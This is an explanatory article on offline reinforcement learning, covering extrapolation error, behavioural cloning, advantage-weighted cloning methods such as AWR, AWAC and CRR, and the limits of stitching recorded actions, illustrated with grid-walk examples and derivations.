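# Action-stitching in offline reinforcement learning: what cloning recorded actions can and cannot achieve

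## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what does stitching mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the program has to learn how to act from a fixed set of recorded interactions alone. This is useful when trial and error is impractical. A hospital, for example, cannot let a half-trained program try out treatments on patients, but it may have years of records of what physicians did and what happened next. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives this example along with dialogue systems and robots.

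A program that only reproduces the recorded actions is of limited use, since the physicians can already do that. The hope is to do better than whoever made the recordings. One way is stitching, which means joining the good part of one recording to the good part of another.

### States, actions and values

The term action-stitching comes from a toy task in *A Policy-Guided Imitation Approach for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). A walker on a grid has to get from a start cell A to a goal cell G. The state is the walker's current cell, and the actions are moves to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The reward is 0 for the move that enters the goal and −1 for every other move, so routes with fewer moves earn more.

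A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. One step of a walk is a transition (s, a, r, s′), which records the state, action, reward and next state. A whole walk is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The examples below set γ = 1, so a route of n moves has a return of −(n − 1).

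Three further quantities describe how good a situation is for a walker who follows a given policy:

```
V(s)    = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …  |  s₀ = s ]
Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …  |  s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]
A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)
```

V is the expected return from following the policy from a given state. Q is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A is Q minus V, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

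Suppose a junction cell M has two exits, one that reaches the goal in two moves and one that takes six, and the walker chooses between them by tossing a coin. The quick exit has Q = −1 and the slow one has Q = −5, so V(M) = −3 and the advantages are +2 and −2. These values depend on the walker's policy. If the walker always took the quick exit, V(M) would be −1 and that exit's advantage would be zero.

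The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), averaged over next states if transitions are random. An algorithm can therefore learn these values from single transitions, without complete trajectories, by passing values backwards from each state to the states before it. Q-learning uses the same procedure but replaces V(s′) with the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′, which gives the values of the best possible policy.

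### What changes when the dataset is fixed

The policy that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, written μ here. It is often a mixture, such as the policies of several physicians or of one program at several stages of its training. Doing better than μ requires acting differently at least some of the time, so the learner has to estimate what would have happened if somebody had acted otherwise. Levine and colleagues describe these questions as counterfactual queries.

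Q-learning estimates the values of unrecorded actions poorly. Its training target for a recorded transition is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The next state s′ comes from the data, but the maximum is taken over every action, so it can select one that nobody took at s′ (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). A neural network still outputs a value for that action, even though no observation constrains it.

Wrong guesses don't cancel out, because maximising favours the ones that are too high. Suppose all eight moves at some cell are equally good, but the dataset covers only two of them. The network has the right value for those two. Its values for the other six are wrong, and each is independently as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that at least one of the six is too high is 1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64, or about 98%, and the maximum is then the largest overestimate. That inflated value enters the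 target for the preceding state, and then the target for the state before that.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and traced it to three sources. First, the dataset may contain little data near the action in question. Second, when the environment is random, a finite sample gives a skewed estimate of where an action leads. Third, training weights each error by how common the state and action are in the dataset, which may differ greatly from how often the new policy will encounter them. An offline learner cannot correct its estimates as an online learner does, by trying the actions it overrates and seeing worse results than it expected.

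Their experiments show that this damage can be large. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the most telling experiment, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm, from the same million steps of experience. The only difference was that one of them had chosen the actions. The other did markedly worse in every trial. The offline agent still did poorly on a dataset with extra random noise, which was meant to cover more of the possible actions. It also did poorly on a million transitions from an expert, where it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken and its value estimates diverged.

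More data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem either. Levine and colleagues reproduce a result for another algorithm, soft actor-critic, on a simulated running robot. The return first rises and then collapses as training continues, and larger datasets do not generally prevent the collapse. They also note that ordinary Q-learning works reasonably well offline on some kinds of dataset, but a user who cannot test the policy has a hard time telling whether their dataset is one of them.

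One way out is never to ask about unrecorded actions at all.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method that stays within the data. It treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the recorded action as the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. With continuous actions, a common alternative is to minimise the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. If states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the trained policy matches the frequency of each action in each recorded state. For example, if the walker went left seven times in ten from a given state, the clone goes left there with probability 0.7.

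Cloning is stable because no training step depends on the value of an untried action. But, as Bista notes, it hardly improves on the behaviour policy, because it does not use the rewards. Small copying errors also add up, since a mistake can take the clone to a state that the recordings do not cover, where further mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues cite a bound showing that, even when every recorded action is optimal, the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow with H² times the error rate. For a learner that may visit new states and get the right actions for them, the bound grows with only H times the error rate. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, ignoring a constant, the first bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is one mistake in total.

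Many offline methods keep the stability of cloning but also use the rewards, giving more weight to recorded actions with a higher advantage. These methods still copy recorded actions, and how much they can gain by copying depends on stitching.

### Two trajectories that cross

Let the dataset hold two walks from A to G that share only the junction M on the way:

```
Trajectory 1:  A ──2 moves──▶ M ──6 moves──▶ G     (8 moves, return −7)
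Trajectory 2:  A ──6 moves──▶ M ──2 moves──▶ G     (8 moves, return −7)
```

The quick way into M followed by the quick way out takes four moves and returns −3. The dataset contains every move on this route, but no one walked the whole route. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of test datasets, defines stitching in much the same way, as combining a trajectory from A to B with another from B to C to form a route from A to C. It distinguishes this from relying on generalisation outside the dataset. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the term this way, defining it as combining segments of different trajectories into new ones that the dataset does not explicitly contain.

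The join is valid because the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens after M depends only on M and the next action, not on how the walker got there. If the walker had picked up a key on the slow way in and needed it for the quick way out, being at M with the key would be a different state from being at M without it, and the trajectories would not cross.

Plain cloning stitches here only by luck. The clone chooses between two recorded actions with equal probability at A and again at M, so it takes four moves a quarter of the time, eight moves half the time and twelve moves the remaining quarter. The average is eight, the same as in the data. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this weakness to cloning's inability to tell good states from bad ones. Values provide that information. The quick exit gives M a value of −1, and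 passing that value back along both routes into M gives −3 for the quick route and −7 for the slow one. A policy that prefers the better recorded action in each state then takes the four-move route every time.

Fu and colleagues designed their Maze2D tasks to test stitching. A controller moves through a maze between randomly chosen goals, and the learner must combine pieces of its recorded paths to find the shortest path to one fixed goal.

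Outside small examples, however, trajectories rarely cross exactly. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. Even on a small board the number of states grows fast. By their count, three boxes on a four-by-four grid can be arranged in 560 ways, and eight boxes on a five-by-five grid in more than a million. In a continuous space, the likelihood that two trajectories share exactly the same state tends to zero, as *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Bortkiewicz and colleagues therefore distinguish exact stitching, through a shared waypoint, from generalised stitching, where the pieces do not meet and the learner has to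 treat similar states as if they were the same. The crossing at M is an example of exact stitching, the kind for which one can state a precise limit.

### Recombining actions or recombining states

Xu and colleagues distinguish two operations that are both called "stitching". They compare them on a toy dataset of two roundabout walks across a grid plus some random moves, using a value function computed from that data. Action-stitching considers only the moves recorded in the current cell and takes the one that leads to the most valuable next cell. State-stitching moves to the most valuable cell within reach that appears in the dataset, even if the dataset doesn't contain that move from the current cell. On their grid, state-stitching finds a shorter path.

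The crossing example also shows the difference between action-stitching and state-stitching. Suppose the four-move route runs through cells A, P, M, Q and G, and that P and Q touch diagonally. Nobody stepped from P to Q in the recorded data, so an action-stitching walker at P has to go on to M. A state-stitching walker can step directly to Q, because Q is a recorded cell, and reaches G in three moves. *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar procedure, which looks for a more valuable recorded state near the next one on a trajectory and generates a new action to reach it.

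Xu and colleagues use this distinction to compare two kinds of offline method. One kind learns the value of the new policy itself, which exposes it to extrapolation error. The other imitates the dataset by filtering trajectories, reweighting transitions or conditioning on an outcome. They argue that the imitating methods can only recombine actions. Cloning can change how often the walker makes each recorded move, but it cannot add new moves. They conclude in their abstract that such methods are "too conservative to surpass the dataset".

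"The best behaviour in the data" can mean the best recorded trajectory, which takes eight moves in the crossing example. Action-stitching takes only four, so it beats that trajectory. The phrase can also mean the best policy that one could assemble by taking, in each state, some action recorded in that state. This policy, called the in-sample optimum, also takes four moves in the example, so action-stitching matches it but does not beat it.

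The limit holds only in the second sense, and exactly when states and actions fit in a table and the clone assigns zero probability to unrecorded actions. Someone who takes the claim in the first sense will expect too little of these methods, because a stitched policy can outperform every run in the dataset. The stitched policy still cannot take the three-move route, even though every cell along that route appears in the data.

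## How does advantage-weighted cloning turn recorded actions into a policy?

Advantage-weighted cloning trains on the same recorded state-action pairs as plain cloning, but gives each pair a weight that grows with the advantage of its action. The usual weight is exp(αA(s, a)), where the user chooses α ≥ 0. The exponential is derived from an optimisation problem, and the derivation also shows why the resulting policy never takes an unrecorded action.

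### Improving on μ while staying close to it

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from an exact expression for how much a new policy π gains over the behaviour policy μ. Write J(π) for the expected return of π, and d_π(s) for the expected number of visits to state s under π, with later visits discounted. Then

```
J(π) − J(μ) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a)
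```

where A is the advantage relative to μ. The crossing example gives a quick check. A walker who tosses a coin at A and again at M has an expected return of −7. Always choosing the quick route has an advantage of +2 at A and another +2 at M, for a total gain of 4, and the four-move route does return −3.

Offline, nobody can run π to measure d_π, the distribution of states it visits. Peng and colleagues replace it with d_μ, the distribution under the behaviour policy μ, which the dataset supplies. This approximation is good only while π acts much like μ, so they limit how far π may move from μ. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, impose the same limit for a different reason, which is to keep the policy away from actions whose values the learner can only guess.

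Both papers measure the distance between the policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(π‖μ) = Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) )
```

It is zero when the two policies agree at s and infinite if π gives any probability to an action that μ never takes.

At each state, then, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

```
Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a)  −  (1/α) KL(π‖μ)
```

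subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. A small α makes departures from μ expensive and a large α makes them cheap. (Peng and colleagues and Nair and colleagues begin with a hard limit, KL ≤ ε, and turn it into this penalty. In principle ε determines α, but in practice they fix α by hand.) Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint on the sum, gives

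```
A(s, a) − (1/α) [ log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s) + 1 ] − λ = 0

log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + αA(s, a) − (1 + αλ)
```

The last bracket is the same for every action at s, so it only rescales the probabilities. Taking exponentials gives the solution:

```
π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(αA(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) = Σ_b μ(b|s) · exp(αA(s, b))
```

Action-stitching is limited because μ(a|s) is a factor in π*(a|s). If μ(a|s) = 0, then π*(a|s) = 0 at every finite α, however large the action's advantage. Raising α can only shift probability among recorded actions.

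Repeating the step does not add new actions either. Some algorithms recompute the advantages for the improved policy and solve the problem again, but they multiply by μ each time, so any action with zero probability under μ keeps zero probability. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) prove this for the tabular case. They also prove that no round makes the policy worse in the decision process defined by the dataset's transition frequencies.

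### From the formula to a training loss

If states and actions fit in a table, the formula is already a usable recipe. One counts how often each action occurs at each state, multiplies by exp(αA) and rescales. But a robot whose states are camera images almost never encounters the same state twice, so there is nothing to count. Instead, one trains a policy π_θ, usually a neural network with parameters θ, to match π* as closely as it can. The mismatch at a state is

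```
KL(π*‖π_θ) = constant − Σ_a π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)
           = constant − (1/Z(s)) Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(αA(s, a)) log π_θ(a|s)
```

A sum over actions weighted by μ(a|s) is an average over the actions that μ chose, and those are the recorded ones. The learner can therefore estimate it by drawing pairs from the dataset, without knowing μ or fitting a model of it. Dropping the factor 1/Z(s) leaves the loss that most implementations minimise:

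```
L(θ) = − E_(s,a)~data [ exp(αA(s, a)) · log π_θ(a|s) ]
```

With α = 0 every weight is 1 and this is plain behavioural cloning.

Minimising KL(π_θ‖π*) instead of KL(π*‖π_θ) would require averaging over actions drawn from π_θ, some of which were never recorded, and the learner would need a value and a behaviour probability for each. Nair and colleagues point out that this direction leads to methods that fit an explicit model of μ.

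Dropping Z(s) changes nothing when the policy is stored as a table, because Z(s) multiplies every term at a state by the same number. In a neural network, which shares parameters across states, dropping it changes how much each state counts. States where the recorded actions differ a lot in quality get more weight, since Z(s) is large there. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, describe the omission as imitating the same improved policy under a slightly different distribution of states. Nair and colleagues tried putting the factor back, estimating it from ten sampled actions per state. On three simulated tasks for a robot hand, success rates after further online training were 84%, 0% and 0% with the factor and 98%, 95% and 54% without it. They suspect that errors in estimating Z(s) outweighed the benefit of the correction.

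### Three actions, one of them unrecorded

Suppose two actions appear equally often in the dataset at some state: *a*, with Q = −4, and *b*, with Q = −6. A third action, *c*, has Q = −2 but does not appear in the data there. The behaviour policy's value is V = −5, so the advantages of *a*, *b* and *c* are +1, −1 and +3.

| Action | μ | Q | A | exp(A) | Policy at α = 1 | Policy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
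| *a* | 0.5 | −4 | +1 | 2.718 | 0.881 | 0.9975 |
| *b* | 0.5 | −6 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| *c* | 0 | −2 | +3 | 20.09 | 0 | 0 |

For α = 1, the probability of *a* is 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368) = 0.881. The expected value rises from −5 under cloning to −4.24 at α = 1 and −4.005 at α = 3. It approaches −4, the value of the best recorded action, and never gets closer to −2 than that. Action *c* would have a larger weight than *a* or *b*, but the loss has no term for it, so the trained policy would be the same even if *c*'s Q were +1,000.

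Now suppose *c* was recorded, but makes up only one in a thousand of the actions at this state, with *a* and *b* sharing the rest equally. The formula gives *c* a probability of 1.3% at α = 1, 45% at α = 3 and 98% at α = 5. So the method can favour a very rare action, as long as the action appears in the data and its estimated advantage is right.

The same arithmetic shows how weighting produces stitching. In the crossing example, the weighted clone at α = 1 takes the quick route 98.2% of the time at both A and M, so it averages 4.14 moves, compared with eight for the plain clone.

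### Why implementations cap the weights

Exponential weights grow quickly with the advantage. In the version of the example where *c* is rare, its weight at α = 3 is about 8,000, while the weight of *a* is about 20, so one transition showing *c* affects the network's update as much as 400 showing *a*. If the advantage of *c* is a fluke or an estimation error, the network learns the error. Peng and colleagues report that weights occasionally become large enough to make the gradients explode, so they cap weights at 20. Wang, Novikov and colleagues use the same cap.

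The cap also changes which policy the method learns. With a cap of 20 in the rare-action example, *c* and *a* have almost the same weight, and the probability of *c* at α = 3 falls from 45% to 0.2%. Capping pulls the policy back towards plain cloning, most strongly for rare, excellent actions. This restriction is separate from the one on support, which gives unrecorded actions zero probability with or without a cap.

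Subtracting V(s) also helps to keep the weights in range. The subtraction scales all the weights within a state equally, so it doesn't affect the policy there, but it strongly affects how much each state counts in training. If the weights were exp(αQ) with α = 1, a state whose actions have values near −4 would count e¹⁰⁰ times as much as one whose actions have values near −104, and the network would hardly train on the second state. When Peng and colleagues removed the subtraction in one of their experiments, performance dropped noticeably.

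### How MARWIL, AWR, AWAC and CRR differ

Several methods use this loss or a close variant. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and turn it into a weight. The setting appears in the papers as β, 1/β or 1/λ, and the table converts all of them to α.

| Method | Weight on a recorded action | Estimate of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| MARWIL | exp(αA) | Return observed in the rest of the trajectory, minus a learned V, divided by its average size |
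| AWR | exp(αA), at most 20, with α = 20 | Return that blends observed rewards with learned values, minus a learned V |
| AWAC | exp(αA), with α = 1 or about 3.3 | Learned Q of the current policy, minus that policy's average |
| CRR, exponential | exp(αA), at most 20, with α = 1 | Learned Q, minus the mean Q of four actions sampled from the current policy |
| CRR, binary | 1 if A > 0, otherwise 0 | As for exponential CRR |
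| CRR, binary max | 1 if A > 0, otherwise 0 | Learned Q, minus the highest Q among four sampled actions |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced MARWIL (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning). They divide the advantage by its average size so that a given α has roughly the same effect in different environments. On TORCS, a car-racing simulator, plain cloning (α = 0) scored 2,710 per episode. Raising α to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 increased the score to 5,583, 6,832, 7,670 and 9,492. They also prove that, with exact advantages, the reweighted policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy in every state. The proof also works with other increasing functions of the advantage in place of the exponential.

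AWR (advantage-weighted regression) derives the same loss from reward-weighted regression, an older method that weights actions by their exponentiated returns. Peng and colleagues designed AWR to alternate between collecting data and training, but it runs unchanged on a fixed dataset, where they describe it as "an advantage-weighted form of behavioral cloning". Its α of 20 is large, but the weights are capped at 20, so all actions with an advantage above ln(20)/20, or about 0.15, count the same.

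AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) and CRR (critic-regularised regression) both replace observed returns with a critic, a learned Q function for the policy being trained. Their weights therefore change as the policy improves, whereas MARWIL's always refer to the policy that made the recordings. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) treats exponential CRR and AWAC as equivalent when no new data come in, and notes that the objective implicitly confines the policy to actions in the dataset. The two methods differ more in purpose than in mathematics, since Nair and colleagues wanted AWAC to train a policy on recordings and then keep improving it through practice, while Wang, Novikov and colleagues used CRR purely offline.

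Stitching depends on whether the advantage comes from returns or from a critic, because an observed return describes only the trajectory it came from. The choice also matters when outcomes are random, as Wang, Novikov and colleagues show with a two-armed slot machine. Arm 1 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, and arm 2 always pays 0.9. Two-thirds of the recorded pulls are of arm 1. Weighting each pull by e^(α × return) gives the two arms total weights in the ratio (e^α + 1) to e^(0.9α), so the cloned policy prefers arm 1 at every α. It chooses arm 1 with probability 60% at α = 1 and 73% at α = 10, because raising α increases the weight of pulls that paid 1 faster than the weight of pulls that paid 0.9. With a critic that has learned the average payoffs, the ratio is 2 to e^(0.4α), and the policy chooses arm 2 with probability 96% at α = 10.

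Peng and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in AWR. They put a single observed return inside the exponential where the derivation calls for an average over the policies that produced the data. They found the biased estimate effective in their experiments.

### Filters that keep only the better transitions

Binary CRR uses the coarsest weighting, a filter. It gives weight 1 to recorded actions whose estimated value is higher than the current policy's and weight 0 to all others, then clones the actions that remain. In the three-action example, with the behaviour policy as the starting point, it would keep *a*, drop *b* and learn to take *a* every time. It has the same limit as the exponential version, since a filter can only remove actions.

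*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) groups MARWIL, AWR, AWAC and CRR with BAIL and ABM as filtered and weighted imitation methods. It proposes replacing α with a quantile, so that the user decides how high an action's value must rank among the values at its state. It also describes how a strict filter can discard every transition at a state. BAIL compares returns with an estimated upper envelope of the data, so this may happen where the estimate is too high.

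How strict a filter should be depends on the task. Wang, Novikov and colleagues compared their variants on simulated bodies, using data from several training runs that included failures. On a simple task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the two filters scored about 860 and the exponential weights scored 664. The authors suggest that the exponential version still copied too many mediocre actions. When the task was to make a humanoid run, the exponential weights scored highest with 586, followed by the binary filter with 412, plain cloning with 382 and the stricter "max" filter with 226. The max filter probably did worse than plain cloning because it kept only 2% to 5% of the recorded actions, which was too few to learn from.

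### What practitioners gain

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, say that weighted cloning is one of the most widely used ways to obtain a policy from a value function because it is simple. Once the advantages are known, training the policy is ordinary supervised learning with a weight on each example. Peng and colleagues say that AWR adds only a few lines of code to a standard supervised learner. Weighted cloning also works with discrete actions, continuous actions or a mixture. Wang, Xiong and colleagues needed a mixture for a mobile battle game, in which they trained on replays of human players. The loss does not require the probabilities with which the players chose their actions, which are unknown.

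The bigger gain is in stability. A standard actor-critic algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions the critic rates highest, which favours actions the critic overestimates. Weighted cloning uses the critic only to rate recorded actions. Wang, Novikov and colleagues compared CRR with D4PG, a standard actor-critic algorithm with the same type of critic. D4PG did well on several easy tasks, but on the running humanoid it scored 1, no better than random actions, while exponential CRR scored 586.

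This protection covers the policy's training targets but not always the critic. AWAC and CRR train their critics partly on values of actions that the current policy proposes. A tabular policy proposes only recorded actions, but a neural network can propose slightly different ones, although its training keeps it near the data. Errors in the values of recorded actions can also do harm. Wang, Novikov and colleagues expected fewer recorded actions to pass CRR's filter as the policy improved, since fewer should beat the policy, but more passed. They concluded that the critic was overrating some recorded actions, which could lead CRR to copy poor ones.

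*GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an elaborate procedure for choosing among candidate actions at run time, but it still trains its policy on recorded actions with capped exponential weights.

Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used AWR in an entry to the LeHome Challenge, a competition in which two robot arms fold clothes. The entry came first of 62 teams in simulation, with 79.6% of folds successful, and second in the final on real robots. Instead of multiplying the loss by a weight, Larchenko draws each recorded frame with a probability proportional to

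```
exp( clip(A, −2, 2) )
```

where clip sets any advantage outside the range −2 to 2 to the nearer end of it. On average this has the same effect as weighting the loss, since a frame that appears twice as often contributes twice as much. It saves computation, because the program spends little time loading and decoding images that would barely affect the result. The best frames come up e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the worst.

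The training was not strictly offline, since the robots kept collecting new attempts. Larchenko also fed the advantage to the policy as an extra input and ran few controlled comparisons, so the result does not show how much the weighting contributed. Larchenko chose weighting because workable folding motions make up a tiny part of all the motions the arms could make. Training that pushes a policy away from bad actions mostly pushes it out of that part altogether, Larchenko argues, whereas reweighting only shifts probability towards good actions the policy already produces. As a result, the policy discovers very little that is new. Larchenko accepted this limitation because the task was to fold a garment reliably at the first attempt, and the policy could already do that some of the time.

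## What is the best that recombining recorded actions can do?

The in-sample optimum is easy to picture using a graph when states and actions fit in a table and each action always leads from a given state to the same next state. The graph has a dot for every state in the dataset and an arrow for every recorded transition, pointing from s to s′ and labelled with the reward. A recorded trajectory is a chain of arrows, and two trajectories that cross share a dot. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains stitching with a similar picture.

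An agent that takes only recorded actions can move only along the arrows in this graph, so the best that action-stitching can do is follow the graph's best path.

### Why no policy confined to recorded actions does better

Write A_D(s) for the set of actions that the dataset D contains at state s. The return of the best path from s satisfies

```
V_D(s) = max over a in A_D(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ V_D(s′) ]
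```

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, and V_D is zero once the walk has ended.

If a policy gives unrecorded actions zero probability, every run from a recorded state s follows a path of arrows, so no run returns more than V_D(s). The policy's value at s is its expected return, an average over these runs, so it is also at most V_D(s).

Some policy also attains this value. In each state it takes a recorded action that achieves the maximum in the equation. It needs no memory, because in a Markov decision process what lies ahead depends only on the current state. (If γ = 1, the argument also needs every endless loop to lose out to stopping, which is true in the examples below because every move costs something.)

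The proof holds regardless of how the policy was trained. In the tabular case, it covers weighted cloning with any α, any increasing weight function and any critic, however accurate. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two ways to restrict a policy to recorded actions. One is to maximise value directly over policies that take only those actions. The other is to penalise KL divergence, as in the derivation of weighted cloning, which also keeps unrecorded actions at zero probability. The first can reach V_D exactly, while the second approaches it as the penalty shrinks, provided it uses the values of the best path.

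That last condition matters because the proof gives only an upper bound, and a method can fall well below it. Implicit Q-learning is designed to reach this maximum, but several of the methods in the previous section use the values of the behaviour policy instead.

### Two trajectories on a 5×5 grid

Let a walker start at (0,0) on a grid of 25 cells and head for (4,4). There are eight move directions, as before, but every move now costs 1, including the last, so a route of n moves returns −n. The dataset holds two trajectories and one stray transition:

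```
A:      (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2) (3,2) (3,1) (4,1) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4)
B:      (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (0,3) (1,3) (1,2) (2,2) (2,3) (3,3) (3,4) (4,4)
Stray:  (3,0) → (4,1)
```

How short a route the walker can find depends on which moves are allowed.

| Moves allowed | Fewest moves | A shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Those of one recorded trajectory | 10 | A or B as recorded |
| Any recorded move (action-stitching) | 8 | (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2) (2,3) (3,3) (3,4) (4,4) |
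| Any move between recorded cells (state-stitching) | 5 | (0,0) (1,0) (2,1) (3,2) (4,3) (4,4) |
| Any move at all | 4 | (0,0) (1,1) (2,2) (3,3) (4,4) |

*Ten.* Each trajectory lists eleven cells, so it has ten moves.

The shortest route the walker can stitch together from A and B takes eight moves. Between the start and the goal, A and B share only the cell (2,2). A gets there in four moves and B in six. From there, A needs six more and B needs four. The possible totals are therefore 4 + 4, 4 + 6, 6 + 4 and 6 + 6, and the smallest is 8. The coordinates provide an independent check. Every recorded move the walker can reach is horizontal or vertical, so it raises the sum of the coordinates by at most 1, and raising that sum from 0 to 8 takes at least eight moves.

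The stray diagonal from (3,0) to (4,1) doesn't help here, because no recorded move leads into (3,0). If the data had also included a step from (2,0) to (3,0), from any source, the walker could have gone (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,1), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4), lowering the best total from 8 moves to 7.

The shortest route state-stitching can produce takes five moves. The stray transition matters here because it shows that a diagonal move adds 1 to both coordinates, and if moves work the same way everywhere, the walker can apply this at other cells. The five-move route in the table makes one horizontal move, three diagonal moves and one vertical move, and every cell on it appears in the data. State-stitching can't produce a four-move route because both coordinates have to rise by 4, so every move would have to be diagonal and the route would pass through (1,1), which neither trajectory visited.

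Crossing a 5×5 grid takes at least four moves, because no move raises a coordinate by more than 1. The walker could work out that a diagonal move from (0,0) leads to (1,1), but the dataset gives no information about (1,1) itself, which could be a wall or a pit.

The four numbers are in this order because each row of the table allows every route that the row above it allows, and usually more, so its best route cannot be worse.

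The route takes 8 moves instead of 4 because four of its moves bring it no closer to the goal. With all moves available, the number of moves needed from a cell is the larger of its two coordinate differences from the goal. The first move, for example, leads to (1,0), which is still four moves away by this measure. At each of the four steps, a different move would have reduced the distance, but the recorded data contained no such move from that cell.

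### Batch-constrained Q-learning finds the best path

Fujimoto and colleagues, who named extrapolation error, also gave an algorithm that computes V_D. Batch-constrained Q-learning changes one thing in ordinary Q-learning, which is the set of actions in the maximum:

```
Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum covers only actions a′ with (s′, a′) in D
```

Here η is the learning rate. The program repeatedly draws recorded transitions and applies the update. At the end, it takes the recorded action with the highest Q in each state.

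On the 5×5 grid, with γ = 1, each visited cell's value converges to minus the number of moves left along the best recorded path. The map below shows the number of moves left from each cell, with (0,0) at the bottom left and dots marking unvisited cells.

```
y=4    ·    ·    ·    1    G
y=3    7    6    3    2    1
y=2    8    5    4    5    2
y=1    9    ·    5    4    3
y=0    8    7    6    4    ·
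      x=0  x=1  x=2  x=3  x=4
```

At (2,2), the recorded move towards (3,2) has value −6 and the one towards (2,3) has value −4. The update takes the maximum, −4, and passes it back along both trajectories. At the start, the resulting value is −8 through (1,0) and −10 through (0,1), so the walker sets off along trajectory A and switches to trajectory B at the crossing.

Ordinary Q-learning fails on the same data, even though it stores its values in a table and has no neural network to introduce errors. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimum of a different decision process. In that process, recorded actions lead where they led in the data, but an unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Suppose the table starts at zero. Every unrecorded move on the grid then keeps the value 0, as if it ended the walk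 without penalty. Every recorded move gets the value −1, because it has a reward of −1 and leads either to the goal or to a cell with an unrecorded move worth 0. The learned policy therefore chooses an unrecorded move at the first step, and its values carry no information about where the goal is. Starting the table at −100 would avoid the problem, because unrecorded moves would then have lower values than walking to the goal.

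Batch-constrained Q-learning removes the false exits from the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy confined to the data, under these conditions:

- The environment is deterministic.
- The dataset is what they call coherent. This means that every next state in it, unless it ends the episode, also appears as the starting state of some transition. Complete trajectories have this property automatically.
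- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The program keeps drawing every recorded transition.

The list does not require the data to cover good actions, or many actions. In a deterministic environment, a single observation shows exactly where an action leads, so the process built from the data agrees with the real one wherever the policy goes. Their related result about accuracy is that a policy's value, learned from the data, is exact for every possible reward function if and only if the policy stays within recorded state-action pairs.

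Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the algorithm matches or outperforms any behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. This holds for the behaviour recorded in the dataset, but not necessarily for the policy that produced it. A physician who makes an excellent choice once in a thousand cases has about a 90% chance of never making it in the hundred cases on file. If the choice is missing from the data and valuable enough, the physician's true expected return can be higher than the in-sample optimum.

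It therefore helps to define the limit from the data rather than from the policy that produced them. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the empirical behaviour policy, meaning the action frequencies in the dataset. It defines the in-sample optimal value function as the fixed point of the same restricted maximum, the values that a further update would leave unchanged. The difference between the true optimum and the in-sample optimum, which the paper calls the inherent performance gap, is four moves on the grid.

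### How much the data have to cover

Recombining recorded actions can match the true optimum when the dataset contains the right actions, and it may need only a few of them. Fujimoto and colleagues' guarantee of the optimum assumes that the program visits every state-action pair infinitely often, which is sufficient but not necessary. The 2025 journal version of *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Hepburn, Jin and Montana, requires only that the dataset contain the optimal pairs.

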